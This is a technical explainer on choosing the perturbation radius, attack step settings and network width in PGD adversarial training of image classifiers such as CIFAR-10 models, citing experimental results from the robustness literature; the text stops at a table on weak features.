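# Choosing the perturbation radius and network width in PGD adversarial training

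## Adversarial training, perturbation radius and network width defined

Adversarial training is a way of training a neural network, usually an image classifier, so that small malicious changes to its input do not change its output. At each training step, an attack algorithm alters each example to raise the network's error as much as possible, and the network is trained on the altered copy. Whoever runs the training must choose the perturbation radius and the size of the network beforehand. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the maximum distance the attack may move an example. The size of the network means above all its width, which is the number of channels or neurons in each layer.

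The method addresses a weakness in networks that recognise images very well. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) describes how these networks can fail when someone perturbs the input slightly. An input altered to cause such a failure is called an adversarial example. In the usual formal definition, z is an adversarial example for a correctly classified input x if z is a valid input, lies within distance ε of x, and receives a different class.

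Most of the experiments on radius and width use two small collections of images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A network receives each CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1.

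Two measures of the distance ε are common. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number in the list, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image is a cube, within which all values can change by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and its ball is round. Radii in the two norms are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 (about 0.031) and a common ℓ2 radius is 128/255 (about 0.5). The ℓ2 radius is sixteen times as large numerically, but a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 ball. An ℓ2 attack with radius 0.5 can change one colour value by half its range, or every value by a little over 2/255.

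### What the radius does to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the effect of the radius ε has an exact formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the classifier compute w·x + b, where w is a list of weights. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. An ℓ∞ attacker lowers the margin most by moving each input value by the full ε, down if y times its weight is positive and up if it is negative. Each move lowers the margin by ε times the absolute value of the weight. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that the margin therefore falls by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

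In this example, the input x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) has label +1, and b is zero. Classifier A has weights (2, −1, 0.5), whose absolute values sum to 3.5. Classifier B has weights (1.5, 0, 0), so it uses only the first input value.

| Radius ε | Margin of A (1.1 − 3.5ε) | Margin of B (0.9 − 1.5ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | −0.30 | 0.30 |

Without an attack, A has the larger margin. At ε = 0.1 the margins are equal, and at ε = 0.4 A misclassifies the example while B still has a positive margin. Scaling up A's weights would not help, because the clean margin and the penalty grow in proportion. A classifier withstands the attack only if ε is below the ratio of its clean margin to ‖w‖₁, which is 0.31 for A and 0.6 for B. The radius therefore sets how heavily weights are penalized, and a classifier trained with a large radius will drop inputs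 that help only a little.

The change in score that an attack can cause also grows with the number of inputs. If 3,072 weights average 0.01 in absolute value, a radius of 8/255 can move the score by almost 1. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under an attack of radius 0.25.

Training such a classifier against the worst case means minimising log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))) over the data. This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, but here the penalty is inside the loss and is subtracted from the margin. Once the margins are large enough, the loss flattens and the penalty has almost no effect, whereas weight decay continues to shrink the weights. If the classifier cannot reach such margins, the penalty remains significant, and Goodfellow and colleagues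 noted that adversarial training then makes underfitting worse.

The linear case carries over only partly to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues held that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear case is therefore a guide to what the radius penalises in a deep network, but does not give a formula for it.

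### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Since no formula gives the worst change to a deep network's input, training has to search for it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole task as one problem with two layers:

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

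Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the input and L for the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If the maximum loss for an example is small enough, no change within the radius can make the network misclassify it. The objective does not cover changes larger than the radius.

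Solving the inner problem exactly is computationally intractable (NP-hard). The cheapest approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, which is exactly right for a linear classifier. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large radii overfit to that narrow set of changes and had no resistance to a stronger attack. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

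δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

The gradient is with respect to the input, α is the step size, and the clip projects onto the ℓ∞ ball. One training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images and give each a random starting change δ inside the ℓ∞ ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value, and move each value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
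3. Pull any value that has left the ball, or the valid pixel range, back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
5. Hold the resulting δ fixed, compute the loss on the altered images, and update the weights θ to lower it.

Suppose a colour value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and the random start moves it to 103. If the gradient stays positive, the next steps raise the value to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection cuts 109 back to 108. The value stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Mądry and colleagues used this ε and α on CIFAR-10 with K = 7. On MNIST, with values from 0 to 1, they took 40 steps of 0.01 within a radius of 0.3. Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so with K = 10 a weight update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

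Step 5 treats the altered image as ordinary data, even though changing the weights also changes the worst δ. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the worst change a gradient-based attack can find, at least on their networks. There could still be rare, worse changes that gradients do not lead to.

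### Plain adversarial training and TRADES

Plain adversarial training is the procedure above: PGD examples only, and the ordinary classification loss. Its main rival comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who split the errors under attack into two parts. Some inputs the network gets wrong even without an attack. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the decision boundary that an attack can push them over. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

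L(f(x), y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x + δ), f(x) )

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists agree and grows as they differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the prediction under attack and does not depend on the label. The regularization weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues divide the penalty by λ, so their 1/λ = 6 is λ = 6 in the formula above, and other papers write β instead. The attack has to start slightly away from the clean image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the image itself.

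On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network and a radius of 0.031, raising λ from 1 to 5 lowered accuracy on clean images from 87.0% to 81.7% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 44.7% to 50.6%. Because λ changes both accuracies even at a fixed radius, a comparison of radii under TRADES means little unless λ is fixed or retuned for each radius.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and test radius. The test radius can differ from the radius used during training.

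The attack matters as much as the radius. An attack can only show that an adversarial example exists; when it finds none, a better attack still might. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps, all at the same radius. (Their MNIST network did far better, with 98.8% clean and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack.)

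The extreme form of the problem is gradient masking, in which a network looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from a single conference relied on it, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not. The signs of masking listed in the paper include a one-step attack beating an iterative one, an attack without access to gradients beating one that has it, and a much larger radius hardly helping the attacker.

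Masking can occur in a network with an ordinary design. If the network gives the true class a probability that the computer rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of the network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing its predictions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one published model that kept 89.48% accuracy under a PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss. Its accuracy was 0% under the same kind of attack with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.

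Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with the scale-free loss. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but one case, and lower by more than ten points in 13 cases. Adversarially trained models lost much less. The Mądry network fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and a TRADES network from 56.43% to 53.08%.

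AutoAttack is still a standard benchmark; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it popular and uses it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then breaks. Masking can also occur in adversarial training. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a very large network with MART, a relative of TRADES, and measured 71.08% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. An error of that size could easily hide a real difference between two widths or two radii, so results that rest on PGD alone deserve some suspicion.

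### Width, depth and the WRN notation

Most of the CIFAR-10 results on network size use wide residual networks, introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016). A residual network consists of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. In the wide version, each block has two convolutional layers, and a layer's width is its number of channels, or feature maps. WRN-n-k denotes a network with a depth of n layers and a widening factor of k. The blocks form three groups, with 16k, 32k and 64k channels. With N blocks in each group, the depth is 6N + 4 (*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019), which explains depths such as 28, 34 and 70.

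A convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters has nine weights for every pair of an input channel and an output channel. Doubling the width doubles the number of both kinds of channel, which quadruples the weights. The number of weights grows only linearly with depth, because each added layer is the same size. Zagoruyko and Komodakis counted 0.6, 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters at a depth of 40 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 8.

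Three members of the family recur in work on robustness, with parameter counts from Gowal and colleagues:

| Network | Blocks per group | Channels in the three groups | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4 | 160, 320, 640 | 36 million |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 | 320, 640, 1,280 | 186 million |
| WRN-70-16 | 11 | 256, 512, 1,024 | 267 million |

Multiplying the number of blocks by k² predicts that the second network is 5 times the size of the first and the third about 7 times. The actual ratios are 5.2 and 7.4. WRN-70-16, the largest network in the table, has more parameters than WRN-34-20 but a fifth fewer channels in each group, so an experiment that compares the two changes width and depth at once, in opposite directions.

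## How the training radius is set and what it changes

Researchers usually train and test a network at the same radius, and they take that radius from earlier work so that readers can compare results. Neither practice is necessary, because the arguments for the usual values are fairly weak and training at exactly the test radius does not always give the best results at that radius.

### Customary values

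Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They wanted the allowed changes to capture which images look alike to people, but they did not derive either radius from a measurement of human vision or a description of a real attacker. They named better measures of similarity as an important direction for research. Later work kept the same numbers. Gowal and colleagues charted the progress of published CIFAR-10 models, all under attacks of radius 8/255. They used the same radius on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 128/255 for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10.

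For ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the ℓ∞ radii are smaller and vary more between papers. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports that robust ImageNet models do not withstand ℓ∞ attacks as large as CIFAR models do. Its ImageNet network, trained against changes of 5/255, classified 59% of clean images correctly and roughly 27% under a 20-step PGD attack. In *Make Some Noise*, De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) used radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, and their best networks were about 38%, 26% and 17% accurate under attack, respectively. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) used several ℓ2 radii, including 3.0.

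In some fields, the radius is chosen mostly by what training can tolerate. *FrameShield* (2025), on detecting unusual events in video, uses 0.5/255 for both training and testing because training at 1/255 or 2/255 was unstable and gave poor results even on clean video. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255. Raising this to 8/255, the usual value for CIFAR-10, slightly lowered the robust models' test accuracy on every dataset, so the usual radius for one kind of image is a poor guide to the right radius for another.

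### The gray-image limit and conversion between norms

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius must be below 0.5 to be useful. No pixel value is more than 0.5 from mid-gray, so an attacker with a radius of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniformly gray one. The classifier has to assign that gray image a single class, so it gets every image from the other classes wrong. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, which used only the one-step FGSM attack.

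The CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is about a sixteenth of this limit, but the MNIST radius of 0.3 is three fifths of it. Such a large radius is possible on MNIST because most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. After a change of 0.3, a black pixel is still at or below 0.3 and a white one at or above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 recovers the digit. No such threshold exists for photographs, which have many values in between.

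Converting between norms depends on the number of values in the image, d. If every value changes by ε, the change has an ℓ2 length of ε√d.

| Images | Values per image (d) | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 length if every value changes by the full radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

An ℓ2 radius of r lets an attacker change every value in an image by r/√d, where d is the number of values. A radius of 3.0 on ImageNet therefore allows a change of 2.0/255 per value, slightly less than a radius of 0.5 allows on CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 radius thus means little without the image size.

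These conversions describe only changes spread evenly over the image. An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into a single value, so perfect robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞ guarantees robustness in ℓ2 only up to a radius of 8/255. In practice, networks often resist larger ℓ2 attacks than this. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network only on ℓ∞ attacks and still measured quite good accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of radius 4.5, which are strong enough to confuse a person. They measured this with PGD, which can miss adversarial examples, so the result is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and perhaps a loose one.

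### Matching the step size and step count to the radius

The radius limits how far the attack may move an input value, but the step size α and the number of steps K determine whether it can reach that limit. K steps can move a value by at most Kα. Mądry and colleagues used a Kα of 14/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on MNIST, each larger than the radius for that dataset.

The steps must add up to more than the radius because the attack starts from a random point, which may lie on the opposite side of the clean image from the worst change. Suppose the gradient for one colour value stays positive throughout, making +8/255 the worst change. With a total movement of 14/255, the value reaches +8/255 from any start above −6/255, which covers 88% of possible starts. If the radius were doubled to 16/255 without changing the steps, only 44% of starts would reach the edge. The experimenter would report a radius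 of 16/255, but the network would mostly train on smaller changes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) avoids this by making each step a quarter of the radius. Its two models train at radii of 0.1 and 0.2, both with 20 attack steps.

Reaching the edge is not enough, however. The loss surface curves, so the attack must also recompute the gradient often enough to follow it. Gowal and colleagues varied the number of steps at a fixed radius of 8/255, using a WRN-28-10 network:

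| Steps | Step size | Largest total movement | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 70.31% | 33.48% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 10/255 | 87.84% | 47.75% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 10/255 | 87.98% | 47.91% |
| 8 | 1.8/255 | 14/255 | 86.32% | 50.05% |
| 10 | 1.8/255 | 18/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 16 | 1.8/255 | 29/255 | 85.90% | 51.31% |

The one-, two- and four-step attacks can all move a value equally far, yet robust accuracy rose by 14 points between one step and two. It improved little beyond eight steps. Compared with the ten-step network, the networks trained with two or four steps had about three points more clean accuracy and about three points less robust accuracy. A weak training attack thus acts partly like a smaller radius. It can also be worse than a smaller radius, because training with fewer than seven steps often produces the gradient masking described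 earlier unless the experimenter takes special care.

The number of steps needed depends on the radius. The loss is nearly linear within a small ball, and Mądry and colleagues noted that a single FGSM step then finds almost the same perturbations as PGD. In experiments by de Jorge and colleagues, the gap in robust accuracy between single-step training and ten-step PGD training grew with the radius.

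Training can also change an image by more than the stated radius. N-FGSM, a single-step method proposed by de Jorge and colleagues, first adds random noise of up to 2ε to each value and then takes an FGSM step of size ε, without projecting the result back into the ε-ball. At a stated radius of 8/255, a training image can therefore differ from the original by up to 24/255 in each value, so ε does not mean quite the same thing in N-FGSM as in PGD training. The random noise does much less harm to clean accuracy, however, than an adversarial change of the same size would.

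ℓ2 attacks follow the same logic, except that each step has a fixed Euclidean length. Gowal and colleagues used ten steps of 15/255 for a radius of 128/255. Ten such steps cover 150/255, which is enough to reach the edge from the centre but leaves little to spare.

### Testing at a different radius

A network's true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as the test radius grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. Experiments have to measure how fast it falls. Mądry and colleagues took the networks they had trained at 0.3 and 8/255 and attacked them at a range of radii. At smaller radii, accuracy was at least as high as at the training radius. Just above the training radius, the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply, so training at 0.3 had given it almost no protection against slightly larger perturbations.

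That experiment holds the training radius fixed. Many published sweeps change the training and test radii together, which makes them easy to misread. For N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, de Jorge and colleagues found that accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.4% to 19.0% as both radii went from 8/255 to 16/255. When they kept the test radius at 8/255 and doubled only the training radius, accuracy under a strong PGD attack fell from 48.1% to 46.5%. Most of the 25-point drop therefore came from the harder test. *SORA* (2026) reports a more recent sweep of another single-step method, in which accuracy under ten-step PGD falls from 66.9% at 4/255 to 27.1% at 16/255. The size of the fall suggests that the test radius rises with the training radius here too, so the figures are little help in choosing the best training radius for a given attacker.

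Answering that question requires keeping the test radius fixed. Gowal and colleagues did this for small increases in the training radius, training WRN-28-10 networks at 8/255, 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 and testing them all at 8/255. They ran the comparison for plain adversarial training and for TRADES, with and without 500,000 extra images labeled by a separate classifier. Their attack combined the PGD parts of AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, another strong PGD attack.

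| Method and training radius | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Plain, 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| Plain, 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| TRADES, 8.8/255 | 82.93% | 52.80% | 86.86% | 59.21% |
| TRADES, 9.6/255 | 81.85% | 52.50% | 85.79% | 58.64% |

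For plain adversarial training without extra data, a 20% larger radius raised robust accuracy by 1.0 point. Ten repeated runs of the 8/255 baseline varied by ±0.23 points in robust accuracy, so the gain is probably real. For the other settings, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks per setting and kept the one that did better on validation images. If the noise is roughly normal, this choice adds about 0.13 points at most, which is too little to explain the gain. Clean accuracy is harder to interpret because it varied by ±1.20 points between baseline runs. The network trained at 8.8/255 did worse on clean images than the one trained at 9.6/255, presumably by chance.

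With extra data, however, plain adversarial training gained only 0.36 points of robust accuracy from the larger radius, against noise of ±0.25, and lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy, well outside the noise. TRADES lost both robust and clean accuracy.

Without extra data, plain adversarial training at 9.6/255 came within 0.1 points of TRADES at 8/255, so a slightly larger radius may provide some of the advantage that papers attribute to TRADES. Gowal and colleagues suggested that TRADES benefits less consistently from a larger radius because its penalty already balances clean and robust accuracy. That is plausible, though TRADES gained 0.9 points at 8.8/255 without extra data.

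None of these effects is large. In the same experiments, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points without extra data, about as much as the larger radius did.

De Jorge and colleagues tried much larger increases in the training radius, using single-step methods and an 18-layer residual network. They trained at radii of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and tested at 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

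| Method | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 81.9 / 48.1 | 73.3 / 50.6 | 61.3 / 46.7 |
| N-FGSM | 80.6 / 48.1 | 71.5 / 50.2 | 63.2 / 46.5 |
| MultiGrad | 82.3 / 47.3 | 75.3 / 50.0 | 71.4 / 0.0 |
| ZeroGrad | 82.6 / 47.1 | 78.1 / 46.4 | 75.4 / 45.6 |
| RS-FGSM | 84.1 / 46.1 | 65.2 / 0.0 | 76.7 / 0.0 |

GradAlign, which adds a penalty to FGSM training that keeps the loss close to linear inside the ball, gained 2.5 points of robust accuracy at a training radius of 12/255 but lost 8.6 points of clean accuracy. N-FGSM had a similar gain and loss. At 16/255, both methods did worse than at 8/255 on both clean and attacked images, so their best training radius for this test lies between 8/255 and 16/255. The zeros are a separate problem, caused by a collapse that single-step training is prone to at large radii. De Jorge and colleagues concluded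 that, taking both accuracies into account, all the methods do best with equal training and test radii. That conclusion depends on how much one values clean accuracy. Someone who cared only about robust accuracy would choose 12/255 for three of the five methods.

These gains may not carry over fully to PGD training. A single-step attack often misses the worst perturbation inside its ball, and a larger ball may partly make up for that. A multi-step attack gets closer to the worst perturbation, so enlarging the ball may help less.

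A recent test with multi-step training found a smaller gain. ReBAT, a method designed to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy, has an optional setting that raises the training radius, for example to 10/255, after the first cut in the learning rate. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares ReBAT with and without this setting on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network. At the end of training, the larger radius raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.70% to 51.09% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.05% to 78.82%. The paper's own method, RPAT++, showed nearly the same trade-off. The gain of 0.4 points is close to the noise that Gowal and colleagues measured in their own set-up, but the loss of more than three points is well above it.

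The choice of checkpoint can also distort a comparison of radii. Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy often falls on test images while still rising on training images, which is called robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting gets worse as the training radius grows towards 8/255, but that the gap between the best and final checkpoints is smaller at 12/255 and 16/255. Comparing only final checkpoints therefore makes 8/255 look worse relative to the larger radii than comparing the best checkpoints would.

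### Why the best training radius can differ from the test radius

It may seem odd that a network should prepare for one attack by training on another. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, studied a model simple enough to show how this happens. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, and its input is yμ plus Gaussian noise, so the two classes form clouds around μ and −μ. The classifier is linear, with weights w and no constant term. As in the earlier linear example, training subtracts a penalty from each margin, here ε_train‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is ‖w‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks and the Euclidean length ‖w‖₂ for ℓ2 attacks. When the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the trained classifier's robust accuracy on new data is

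Φ( (μ·w − ε_test‖w‖_q) / ‖w‖₂ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The test radius appears in this formula, but the training radius does not. It matters only through the weights that training produces. Those weights come from a limited sample and contain some of its noise, and the penalty ε_train‖w‖_q changes how much of that noise they absorb. The training radius is in effect a regularization setting, and its best value depends on how noisy the weights would otherwise be.

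In the ℓ2 case, the formula reduces to Φ(‖μ‖₂ cos φ − ε_test), where φ is the angle between w and μ. Whatever the test radius, including zero, the best weights are those closest in direction to μ, so the best training radius does not depend on the test radius.

Whether a linear classifier can get every training example right under attack depends on the amount of data. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi let the number of examples n and the input dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio n/d, and found that such a classifier exists until n/d exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls as the training radius rises, because a stronger attack makes the examples harder to separate.

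For ℓ2 attacks below the threshold, the training radius has no effect on clean accuracy and so, by the formula above, no effect on robust accuracy at a fixed test radius. Above the threshold, clean accuracy rose with the training radius at every plotted ratio, until the penalty became so strong that training set all the weights to zero. The best training radius above the threshold is therefore much larger than the test radius.

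ℓ∞ attacks behave differently, because the penalty in the formula then depends on how the weights are spread over the inputs. Below the threshold, increasing the training radius lowers clean accuracy. Above it, clean accuracy first rises and then falls, and the turning point moves with n/d. If the aim is clean accuracy alone, the best training radius is large enough to make the training data inseparable, and it shrinks as data become more plentiful. The same held in an example with a test radius of 0.3, scaled to the distance between the classes: the more examples per input, the smaller the best training radius. (The text describes this example as ℓ∞, while the caption of its figure has ℓ1.) Simulations with 400 inputs matched the predicted accuracies closely.

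This theory covers linear classifiers on Gaussian data, so it cannot be used to choose a radius for an image network. But its prediction about data agrees with the results of Gowal and colleagues, where 500,000 extra images shrank the benefit of a larger radius under plain adversarial training and reversed it under TRADES. This is one comparison on one dataset, but it is what we would expect if the extra radius mainly compensates for a shortage of data.

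Other theoretical results differ on whether the training radius should be larger or smaller than the test radius. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves that, against an adversary that can shift the whole data distribution by a limited amount, guaranteeing robustness on test data generally requires a larger attack budget in training than in testing. The extra budget covers the difference between the training sample and the population. However, the radius needed for a guarantee may not be the one that gives the best accuracy. The paper's experiment trains at 8/255 and tests at smaller radii such as 6/255 and 4/255. It shows that the method also does well against weaker attacks, but it does not compare training radii for a fixed attacker.

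*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes a case in which the best training radius is zero. The classifier is again linear, the data contain no label noise, and there are fewer examples than input dimensions. For the kinds of perturbation the paper defines, robust error then rises steadily with the training radius, even when the test attack is the same kind used in training. This resembles what Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found for clean accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks when data are scarce. It also shows that a larger radius is not always better when data are scarce. The effect depends on whether the extra penalty removes noise or signal from the weights.

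### Radii for other aims

The customary radii tend to be too large when adversarial training is used for something other than defending against an attacker, such as making a network resistant to ordinary image corruption like blur, noise, fog and compression. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) trained 18-layer networks at a range of ℓ∞ radii and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Accuracy on the corrupted images was 74.5% with standard training, 73.8% with adversarial training at 8/255, and 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255.

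The likely reason is that accuracy on corrupted images cannot stay high when accuracy on clean images falls. With a training radius of 1/255, the network still classified 93.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.1% after standard training. Earlier papers had tested existing robust models without adjusting the radius, and most concluded that adversarial training does not help against corruption.

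It is somewhat surprising that such a small radius helps, because the corruptions move images much further than 1/255. Kireev and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on random Gaussian noise. Nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have about the same length in a space with as many dimensions as an image, so a network trained only on noisy images learns to handle changes of that length and does worse on smaller and larger ones. Adversarial training covers the whole ball and did not have this weakness.

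Adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch gave 85.0% accuracy on the corrupted images, compared with 83.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training, which did a little better than ℓ∞. However, the test includes noise among its corruptions, which favours training with noise. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy only slightly, from 47.5% with standard training to 47.7% with the best ℓ∞ radius and 48.4% with the best ℓ2 radius.

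Kireev and colleagues also measured calibration, or how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average mismatch fell from 16.6% with standard training to 10.8% with adversarial training at a radius of 1/255, and tended to keep falling at larger radii. This further fall is less useful than it seems, because a classifier can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between classes, for example by giving every class the same probability.

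The best radius is different again for transfer learning, in which a developer trains a network on a large dataset such as ImageNet and then adapts it to a smaller task. Salman and colleagues trained ImageNet networks at several ℓ2 radii and transferred them to 12 other datasets. When they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its features, the best robust network reached 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the best standard one reached 81.3%. Retraining the whole network instead brought the accuracies closer, to 98.7% and 97.7%.

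The best radius was 3.0 for CIFAR-10, 1.0 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times smaller for most of the other target datasets. Salman and colleagues proposed that the best radius varies because tasks that depend on fine detail need a smaller one. For example, a single pixel might determine the class, with a value of 0 for one class and a small number s for the other. A standard network can separate the classes however small s is, but a network trained to ignore changes of size ε cannot once s is smaller than ε.

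Image size has a similar effect. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 224 pixels a side to fit an ImageNet network turns each pixel into about 49 and multiplies ℓ2 distances by about seven. A radius of 3.0 at the larger size corresponds to roughly 0.43 at the original size, close to the usual 0.5. To test their explanation, Salman and colleagues shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again before transfer. This removed the fine detail, and the radius then had much the same effect across the datasets.

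## Why clean accuracy falls as the radius grows

Networks trained at a larger radius usually classify fewer unaltered images correctly. Some researchers attribute this drop in accuracy to the data, which would make it unavoidable with any training method. If it instead comes from how networks learn from limited data, as others argue, more images or better methods should reduce it.

### Weak features that an attack can reverse

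*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple task in which the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

A single weak feature says almost nothing about the label, but the average of all d has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. Its sign is therefore right with probability Φ(η√d), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and this exceeds 99% once η reaches 3/√d. An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε shifts every weak feature towards the wrong class at once, which lowers the probability to Φ((η − ε)√d). With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the accuracies are:

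| Radius ε | Average of the weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

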